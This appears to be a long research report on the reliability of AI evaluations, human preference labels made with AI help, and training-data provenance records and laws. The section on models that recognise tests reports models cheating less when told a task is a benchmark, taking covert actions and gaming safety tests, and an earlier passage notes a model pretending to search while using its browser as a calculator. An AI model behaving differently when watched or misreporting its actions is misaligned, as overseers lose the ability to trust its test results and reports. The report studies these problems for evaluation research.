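The first point helps, because nobody chose the original questions for being hard for those 16 models. But all 18 models come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose earlier models were used to select the questions, and a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses. The researchers also used answers from the tested models when they checked the questions and decided which variation to drop from each group. The second point is weak evidence about selection, because the variations went through the same kind of filter and stayed in the test only if at least one of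 seven models got them wrong.

Those seven were three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, so OpenAI's mistakes probably had less influence on the test. OpenAI models took the top two places. They may be better, but the scores alone can't rule out that the selection helped them.

Four people answered each original question, and the researchers removed any that fewer than three got right. Individual accuracy was 80.3% on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained after this and a further check for faulty questions. Some of that rise is automatic, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions and to calculate the accuracy, so no remaining original question could have a human score below 75%.

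Google's Gemini also generated most of the pictures and graded the answers. Models from other companies did best on the picture questions, which is some reassurance that this didn't favor Google's own models. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers that Gemini had marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. That review couldn't reveal wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

None of this undermines the main finding, that models often fail at easy tasks they can usually do. But the selection matters for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making this estimate at OpenAI. One used difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other took a uniform sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had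 the new model write the next reply.

When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the difficult prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the uniform sample. One likely reason is that prompts chosen because an old model failed on them exaggerate how often that model fails, so its successor can seem better even if it isn't. The uniform sample's frequency estimates were sometimes inaccurate. For example, it underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

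### Models that recognise a test

A representative set of questions can still mislead if the model recognises that it is taking a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". People wrote some of the tests, including problems from a mathematics competition, so models can recognise a test without signs that an AI wrote it.

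Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found the same ability in 12 models from several developers. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the models would tell which was which 76% to 89% of the time. In the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to near the American level in a few months.

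The origin of the transcripts also affects these measurements. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model that judged transcripts rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. Which model had written a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores; ideally, it would have accounted for none. A researcher who mixes conversations from several models may therefore be partly measuring which model wrote them.

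A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. Developers can look for remarks about testing in a model's reasoning, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead compared six open models' activations on test prompts and ordinary ones, and found that they differed.

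The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is newer and more mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate changed little, from 57% to 53%.

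Anthropic's audits suggest that recognizing a test often affects what its models do. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked internal signs of test recognition to a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

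When a model can recognise a test, a good score may be almost no evidence that the model is honest. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or to cheat in real use. An honest model passes the test 95% of the time, and a cheating one passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test. A pass then raises the probability that the model is honest from 50% to 83%. Now suppose a cheating model recognises the test 80% of the time and passes as often as an honest one when it does. It passes 80% of the time overall, so a pass raises the probability of honesty only to 54%. A failure can also be hard to interpret, because a model may misbehave when it recognises a simulation and concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

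Test scenarios that start from real conversations are harder to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 labeled Williams and colleagues' simulations as tests about as often as it did real conversations. Realistic simulation is harder when the model being tested uses tools, because another model has to invent what each tool would return. When a GPT-5.4 model compared real and simulated endings of the same task, it at first mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original files, past tool responses and other records, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, though another judge might do better.

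Real conversations contain few of the most dangerous situations. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Testers therefore have to invent these scenarios, and a model may then recognize the test from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that developers probably do not yet use models for many high-stakes tasks, so a model that receives one has good reason to suspect it is being tested.

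## Human preference labels made with AI help

OpenAI relies on thousands of outside contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that several of them had lost the work for using AI to do it (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) had described one of these rating projects, in which a contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT.

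404 Media obtained internal documents that set out some of the rules. One is for contractors who check other contractors' work for AI use. It forbids these reviewers to use AI themselves, even Grammarly or AI translation, or to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because "They are not reliable." Reviewers should "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and they must not tell a suspect what gave them away, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, a company that hires some of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

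The rest of the story comes from contractors who spoke anonymously. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts suggest that contractors are familiar with the practice, but they don't show what share of contractors use AI.

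To detect AI help, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two clues can help with a written critique but not with a preference label, which has no wording or punctuation.

### The same letter from two sources

When a preference label says "A", the rater may have chosen it or copied it from a chatbot. Only a label the rater chose records what a person prefers, but no test of the label alone can tell the two apart.

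Suppose a developer wants to know how well an AI judge predicts people's choices between two answers. The judge in fact agrees with people 80% of the time. Unknown to the developer, raters copied 30% of the "human" labels from the same judge, and they did so as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The judge agrees with all the copied labels, so the measured agreement is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%.

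Labels copied from the judge make it look better than it is, and the file doesn't show which labels were copied. The measured agreement would be 86% if people made every label themselves and the judge agreed with 86% of them, or if half the labels were copied from the judge and it agreed with only 72% of the rest.

The error can also lead the developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a rival agrees with people 83% of the time and with the first judge 80% of the time. Its measured agreement is 0.7 × 83% + 0.3 × 80%, or about 82%, so the better judge looks worse. If the raters had instead copied from a third model that agrees with the first judge 90% of the time, the first judge would gain less and score 83%.

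Although 30% of the labels were copied from the judge, only 6% (30% × 20%) differ from what the raters would have chosen, because the judge would have agreed with them on the other 80% of the copied questions. This limits the damage to training, but all of these errors come from the judge, so a model trained on the labels learns to repeat them.

### When people review an AI's suggestions

Secret copying is hard to study, but researchers can show people AI suggestions openly and measure how their labels change. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support. Workers marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled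 each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

One group worked without help. Three groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list marked "from AI", or options already highlighted. A fifth group saw a plain list from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The ranges in the table cover the different ways of presenting suggestions, and the F1 figures come from the plain lists. F1 is again high only if a model finds most of the workers' themes and adds few others.

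| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1, with the workers' labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's F1, with the workers' labels as the answer key | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 91 seconds |

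The models' labels were the same in both columns, and only the answer key differed. Each model scored 0.79 against a key that its own suggestions had shaped. Workers accepted most of the suggestions even after being told that they came from AI.

The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. Without help, workers found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in only four excerpts, making it the rarest inner motive for people's vaccine decisions. With GPT-4's list, they found it in 19, and it tied for second most common.

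Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, though they may have spent some of their time on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident that they understood the task. They failed about as many attention checks as the unaided workers, so simple carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Some of the change may have been an improvement. Someone choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of right answers, so the experiment can't separate useful reminders from deference. Either way, the second set of labels is not an independent test of the model that helped produce it. The workers were also identifying themes in a text rather than choosing between two answers, so the effect on preference labels could be larger or smaller.

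### How many raters use AI

The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers use AI comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). The researchers paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-generated, or 15 (33%) at a 98% confidence threshold. The researchers had logged keystrokes, and the classifier classified as human-written all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

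With so few summaries, the true rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 61%. Summarising is also laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so it may attract more AI use than a quick choice between two answers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the rate on a summarising task at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. But summaries from workers asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords.

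More recently, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had, perhaps because they were better at spotting it or had run more studies. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The survey measured how many researchers noticed AI use, not the share of answers that involved it, and researchers who worry about the problem may have been more likely to respond.

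A 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific is more reassuring. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon's team checked about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably had not written. On Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Gordon suspects that old-fashioned scripted bots wrote the flagged answers, because those answers were poor, whereas real chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures.

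In a trial, Prolific's checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. But Prolific funded the study and has not let outside researchers test the checker. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate such surveys, raised both objections and declined to collaborate. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the result might have been different with less reliable workers.

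None of these studies measured copying in preference labels, so the 30% in the example is an assumption. Having a chatbot complete a whole survey is different from asking it about a difficult comparison and then clicking on the answer it recommends. The click leaves no generated text for a checker to examine.

### Looking for what the AI's labels don't explain

You can't tell from one label whether a rater copied it, but the rater's labels on many questions can provide evidence. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the right answers.

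Zhang and colleagues test whether raters agree more than an AI's labels can explain. Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because two raters who copy the same chatbot agree perfectly. The developer has an AI label the same questions and groups the questions by the AI's answers. Within a group, such as the questions where the AI chose A, the method gives one rater a point if their answer to a question matches a second rater's answer to the same question. It subtracts a point if the first rater's answer matches the second rater's answer to a different question in the group. It repeats this with other questions, groups and raters, and averages the results.

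Suppose most people prefer A on 80% of the questions where the AI chose A, and B on the other 20%. Two careful raters each report the majority preference 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their answers to the same question match 82% of the time. Their answers to two different questions match 62% of the time, because both raters usually choose A. A careful rater's average score is the difference, about 0.2.

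A rater who copies the AI chooses A on every question in the group. A careful colleague chooses A on 74% of them, so the two match 74% of the time whether their answers are compared on the same question or on different ones, and the copier's average score is zero. Two copiers also score zero, because they match 100% of the time in both comparisons. A rater who chooses at random scores zero on average too.

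The strongest guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove requires the developer's AI labels to account for nearly everything that copied labels have in common with each other and with the truth. This condition usually failed when they tested five models. Even two answers from the same model remained related after they allowed for a third. A weaker condition, that careful raters still have more in common with each other than with the copiers, generally held when the developer and the copiers used the same model. It is enough to deal with people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, but it does not rule out someone who works out an honest answer and then blends it with the AI's to raise their score.

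The researchers tested the method on 10,461 human-labelled comparisons of AI answers, replacing some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, others chose at random, and others gave the most common label 90% of the time. On average, the method ranked an original rater above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. Some of the original raters may have been cheating too, which would make the method look worse than it is.

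That performance is useful for judging the overall quality of a dataset, but an employer who dismissed people based on these scores would make many mistakes. The method also becomes less reliable if copiers use a different model from the developer's, because information in their labels that the developer's AI labels don't explain can look like human judgement. And because the scores depend on what raters have in common, an honest person with unusual tastes could score as badly as a copier. Anyone who wants to know what people prefer should be especially reluctant to remove that person's labels.

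### Are unaided labels any better?

A contractor who has trained models for several companies told Cox that they choose answers at random or deliberately pick the worst. So a label made without any AI help can still fail to reflect the person's preference.

Even sincere raters can be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public collections of ratings on scales up to 100. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and gave one 100 and the other 0. When one person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in the first collection and 36% in the second. The items were not always identical, so some of these differences may have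 been reasonable.

Adding raters would not necessarily solve the problem, because the inconsistency was not random. In the second collection, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

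People may also be only weakly attached to their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. In 91% of these 200 cases, they did not object. Some gave reasons for preferring the answer they had just rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

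The swap came after people chose, so it does not show that their original choices were arbitrary. Some people may have noticed the swap but assumed the website was right, and 40% showed some awareness that something had changed. Still, developers who ask raters to explain their labels can't treat a fluent explanation as proof that the label is sound.

Wu also tested whether a developer would notice bad labels. Wu reversed some of the labels on 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, then trained scoring models on them. With 10% of the labels reversed, a small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers halved when about 16% were reversed. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

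Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. This may matter for labels copied from a chatbot, because a person and a chatbot probably disagree most often on close comparisons.

AI judges may not solve this problem. When Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when the prompt said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, most switched to it, with a median rate of 91% among the 13 models that Wu had tested correctly.

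Inconsistent human labels still have an advantage over copied ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They could also call the answers about equal, but if we assume for simplicity that they had only two options and that errors on the two occasions were independent, 68% is what we would expect from labels that each matched the rater's settled preference 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

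On these assumptions, one label from such a rater is no more reliable a sign of the rater's preference than the verdict of an AI judge that predicts it 80% of the time. But if nine such raters share a preference and err independently, a majority vote will identify it 98% of the time, while nine labels copied from one verdict by the judge will be right only 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues' results show that real errors are less independent, so the true advantage of using nine raters is smaller.

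Developers can also repeat questions to estimate how inconsistent raters are, and allow for that inconsistency. Repeating questions doesn't reveal which raters copy a chatbot's answers, and may even make those raters look the most reliable if the chatbot gives them the same answer each time.

### Facts and tastes

Whether AI help improves a label depends on what the label is meant to record. Jain and colleagues point out that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. However well an AI predicts which of two poems a reader will like, the reader's own reaction is the correct label. Jain and colleagues also expect people's values to keep changing, so a model trained on old labels will need new ones.

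If the label records whether an answer contains a false statement, the rater's judgment doesn't determine which label is correct. AI help can then make the label more accurate, although, as in the fact-checking experiments, it is safer for the AI to give the rater evidence than a verdict.

For questions that a written rule can settle, it may hardly matter whether a person or a model applies it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. Thirteen models and the three authors labelled 100 texts from each study, using the same written instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people's average agreement with each other was 0.61 on the seven tasks where they agreed most. Their agreement with every model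 but the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64 on those tasks. On the other seven, people's agreement with each other fell to 0.28, and their agreement with the same models was between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the people, which suggests that unclear texts or instructions caused much of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the people.

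A group of 165 online workers agreed with the three authors much less than the models did. This is a reason to be careful with Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where the reference labels made without AI help came from a majority vote of such workers. GPT-4's low initial score may have been partly due to the workers' labels.

Nakamura and colleagues' coders were not trained for the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so trained coders might have agreed with each other more than with the models. Similar average agreement also doesn't mean that the models' errors are independent, because several models may misapply an instruction in the same way, as AI judges often do.

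Many preference labels mix facts with taste. A rater may prefer a clearly written medical answer without noticing that it gives the wrong dose. If an AI points to the correct dose in a reliable source, the rater can make a better-informed choice that is still their own. If the AI only says that the other answer is better and the rater agrees, the label may record little more than the AI's opinion. A developer could ask raters to choose before they see any AI help, then show them evidence and ask again, and keep both labels. The second label would probably differ little from the first for poems, where the choice is mostly a matter of taste.

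Some developers already plan for AI help. The human annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to collect preference data, followed a guideline that covered the use of language models and web search. To label more pairs, the developers gave models a version of the same guideline and a note on how objective and how controversial each pair was. Researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues drew similar distinctions. Of the 120 who gave a view, 61 accepted AI help in some circumstances, such as correcting grammar or answering factual questions, and 14 said it was never acceptable.

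When raters use AI help openly, the developer can withhold it from some of them at random and measure how much it changes the labels. The developer can't make this comparison if raters use AI secretly, because it doesn't know who had help.

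## Records of origin and the laws that require them

Records of where data came from are most reliable when they are made at the same time as the data. If a rater copies a choice from a chatbot, nobody can recover that fact from the letter "A" in a file. Longer texts carry more traces of their source, but rewriting hid many of those traces from Armstrong's classifiers.

### What to write down

Suppose a developer has a model write practice questions from a set of textbooks. A useful record includes the exact model version, the prompt and settings, the textbook passage behind each question, the rule for keeping or discarding questions, and any later edits or human review. The version helps the developer work out how closely the model is related to one later trained on the questions, which affects whether a hidden preference will pass between them. The selection rule shows whether ten good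 questions were all the model wrote or the best of a hundred. The entry on human review should record whether the reviewer saw an AI's opinion before judging a question.

*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) shows why later analysis can't make up for a missing entry. In one case, a developer generates a training item from source A. In another, the developer generates an identical item from source B, and someone later tags it with A's name. Anyone tracing a model's behaviour back to source A should count the item only in the first case. But if the record doesn't specify whether the tag means "generated from" or something looser, the stored data are the same in both cases, and no method of analysis can tell them apart.

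### A record for 113 recordings

Chang and Zhu audited the records behind a set of synthetic Japanese recordings in which one carer briefs the next about the people in their care. The developers wrote 32 scenarios by hand. Models turned these into structured notes with checklists of facts, then into scripts in spoken Japanese, which speech software read aloud in several voices. In some cases, the developers afterwards deliberately introduced an omission or a false statement.

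The audit covered 113 recordings, about 93 minutes of sound. Each had an identifier that linked it to its transcript, note, checklist and any human review. These records were enough to establish which documents belonged together and what the collection covered, but not whether the notes were right. Reviewers had rated 75 recordings for realism, one reviewer each, and found 72 natural, but a recording can sound natural and still give a wrong dose. Other reviewers had checked 12 notes and changed eight. This isn't an error rate for the collection, because the developers had selected what to review.

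The records contained several kinds of warning that would look alike in a spreadsheet. One meant that the output of speech-recognition software didn't match the script. The developers kept those recordings in the training data because nobody had measured how reliable the warning was. Another marked errors the developers had planted, and they excluded those recordings from training. If someone merged the two warnings into a column called "error", they could no longer use that column to test an error detector.

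For a separate training set, the records were good enough for an investigator to tell what went into each model. Two training runs had used the same 182 recordings, and the stored outputs exactly matched the 39 recordings held back for testing. But finding out which recording caused a particular behaviour would take further experiments, such as retraining without it.

The records were much weaker on where the recordings came from. They listed the generating models only by floating aliases, which are names that a company can point at a new version at any time. They didn't show which speech software or code had produced each recording, and one prompt used for checking had no version number. If one version of a generating model turned out to have a hidden trait, these records would not show which recordings it had affected.

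### Watermarks, signatures and audits

A developer can also put a mark in the output itself. One common kind of text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division after each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can then count the words from the favoured half. Unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, and chance typically shifts the count by about seven. If the model picks from the favoured half 70% of the time, the count is about 140, which would almost never happen by chance.

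If someone then paraphrases the text and half the words lose the watermark's pattern, the count of matching words falls to about 120. Two or three in a thousand unmarked texts also reach that count, so a developer who scans a million of them at that threshold will wrongly flag two or three thousand. A preference label is too short to carry a watermark.

Signed metadata records a file's origin without changing its content. The producer attaches a statement of origin to the file, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file or statement changes) and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key made that statement about exactly that file. C2PA, an industry standard for pictures and other media, works roughly like this. The signature no longer matches if someone changes even a comma, but text pasted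 into a new document doesn't carry the statement with it.

Statistical audits try to determine what a finished model was trained on. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a company secretly fine-tunes a model on an online clinic's patient-doctor conversations, then claims that it used only synthetic conversations from ChatGPT. The clinic can question the model but can't see its weights or the company's logs, and it is too late to watermark data that have already leaked. A cryptographic proof of what the model was trained on would settle the dispute, but it would require the company's cooperation, and Huang and colleagues consider such proofs prohibitively expensive.

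The usual audit, membership inference, checks whether a model predicts particular texts unusually well. A lower score is supposed to mean that the model trained on them. Huang and colleagues tried the audit on a small Qwen model trained on a paraphrased version of the clinic's data. The clinic's conversations scored 0.411 and ChatGPT's scored 0.115, so the audit identified the wrong source. Huang and colleagues attribute the error to the simplicity of ChatGPT's synthetic conversations, which made them easier to predict whether or not the model had trained on them.

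Their own method collects text from the model with as little outside prompting as possible, then tests whether it resembles the clinic's data in both meaning and choice of words. Distinctive words such as "ChatDoctor" survived paraphrasing, and they also survived when the company trained a teacher on the real data and passed on its knowledge through synthetic conversations. Huang and colleagues define an auditor's advantage as

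P(auditor accuses | company used the data) − P(auditor accuses | company did not),

so an auditor who catches 90% of guilty companies and wrongly accuses 10% of innocent ones has an advantage of 0.8. They report that their method consistently beat earlier ones on medical and legal data.

The clinic could run this test because it had its own data to compare. An overseer trying to identify which of many models wrote a dataset may have nothing to compare it with. The test also assumes that the alternative source is independent. If ChatGPT had trained on the clinic's conversations, its text might show some of the same patterns.

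| Method | What it can show | What defeats it | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's record | Every step that the producer logged | Missing or false entries, or a lost link between record and data | The producer |
| Watermark | That a model using a certain key probably chose the words | Heavy rewriting or very short outputs | Whoever holds the key and runs the detector |
| Signed metadata | That the key's holder made this statement about this exact file | Copying the content without the metadata, or stealing the key | The signer, and whoever vouches that the key is theirs |
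| Statistical audit | That a model's outputs resemble a known dataset more than chance would explain | Having no reference data, or comparing sources that are not independent | The auditor, and whoever supplies the reference data |

Only the producer's record can document the prompt, the selection rule and the human review. Two governments now require developers to publish some of the information in these records.

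### The European template

Under the European Union's AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Its section on synthetic data applies when a provider trains a model directly on another model's outputs, for example through distillation (training a student on a teacher's outputs) or AI feedback. The provider must state:

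- whether it created such data, or had someone else create them
- whether the data are text, images, video, audio or something else
- the names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, with links to those models' own summaries where available
- information about any other models that generated the data, including the provider's own unreleased ones.

If the teacher is on the market, an overseer should learn its name. That is valuable, but the name may not include a version, because the provider must give a versioned name only for the model that the summary describes. If the teacher is unreleased, the provider must give "information" about it, including a general description of its training data where known and where people need it to exercise their legal rights. The form doesn't expressly require the unreleased teacher's name. A laboratory that trains its public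 models on the outputs of a stronger internal model could therefore comply and still leave outsiders unsure which model it used.

The section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, such as writing captions for pictures. It is unclear whether a model that paraphrases human documents is enriching them or creating new ones. Gisler and colleagues passed on a preference for dolphins through paraphrases, so a developer who counted paraphrasing as enriching might leave out data that can pass on such a preference.

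Other synthetic data may appear elsewhere in the form with less detail. Providers report ready-made public datasets separately and must name only those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type. They describe the rest in general terms and may mention that content is synthetic. Human-labelled data need only a narrative description, and the form has no question about whether the raters used AI.

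Providers don't have to disclose how much of the data is synthetic. They give the total size for each type of data in one of three broad ranges. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, and listed synthetic data beside public, partner and human-generated material. Readers can't tell from those entries whether models wrote a hundredth of the text or half of it.

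The Commission designed the form mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, which explains much of this. It mentions distillation as a matter of fair competition between companies, not of safety.

Providers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, they have until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

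### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that developers make available to the public there, including those released since 2022. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets covering 12 topics. The last topic is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Developers can answer "yes" without explaining what the synthetic data were for.

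Two other topics could reveal a little more. Developers must give the "sources or owners" of their datasets, and a model is arguably the source of what it writes, though the law doesn't state this explicitly. Developers must also disclose whether and why they cleaned or modified the data.

The law defines synthetic data generation as making artificial data from "seed data", with some of the same statistical characteristics. A teacher model that writes a million answers from brief instructions has no obvious seed data, so a developer could argue that the definition doesn't apply and answer "no". However, the law counts testing and validation as training, so developers must also document test questions, whereas the European summary covers only training.

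Companies have disclosed little. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements and found that neither identified specific datasets and that both mentioned synthetic data only as a general category. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data", which implies a teacher without identifying it. An overseer could not tell from such sentences whether a teacher and student shared a base model.

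Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. On 4 March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend it while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) prints long extracts from the decision. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, because they help customers choose between models. A customer might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data. But Bernal also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and left open whether high-level summaries would be much use to consumers.

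The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The lower court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still publish the information AB 2013 requires. The law contains no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

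### False and incomplete records

A company's account of its own data is a claim that may be wrong. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A signature on the list would not have shown that it was complete.

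Detailed records are easier to check than vague ones, though. If a record gives the exact model version, prompt and settings, an inspector with access to the model can generate an item again and see whether it closely matches the stored one. If 1% of the entries are false in a way this check would expose, checking 300 at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. Floating aliases like those in Chang and Zhu's records can rule out this check because they don't specify the exact model version. A statement like "We also develop our systems using synthetic data" rules it out too, because it doesn't identify a model, prompt or settings.

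Outside evidence can also contradict a record. The company in Huang and colleagues' dispute had an account of its data, and the clinic's audit was a way to test it. A company that sells data as human-made has a reason to conceal a model's help and little reason to invent it, so its admission that a model helped is more credible than its denial.

Human review is the hardest entry in a record of origin to verify because nobody can rerun a person's choice. The developer can ask another rater the same question, but a different answer doesn't prove that the first rater used a chatbot.

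### Secrecy, labour and privacy

Companies object to training data disclosure laws mainly because they could lose trade secrets. xAI said in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

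That reply is persuasive for summaries as thin as the existing ones. It would be much less persuasive for full records of prompts and selection rules, which come close to a recipe for the dataset. But a regulator or outside auditor could read the full records in confidence while the public sees a summary. Chang and Zhu suggest this kind of controlled access for qualified researchers, who would sign a data-use agreement.

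The work of recording origin depends mostly on when it is done. Software can log a model version, a prompt and a hash as it generates each item, with little extra work. Reconstructing these details years later may be impossible, and the Commission allows providers of models from before August 2025 to leave gaps if they state and justify them. Human review takes a lot of work whenever it is done. Chang and Zhu had only one realism rating for each recording, so they couldn't measure whether raters agreed.

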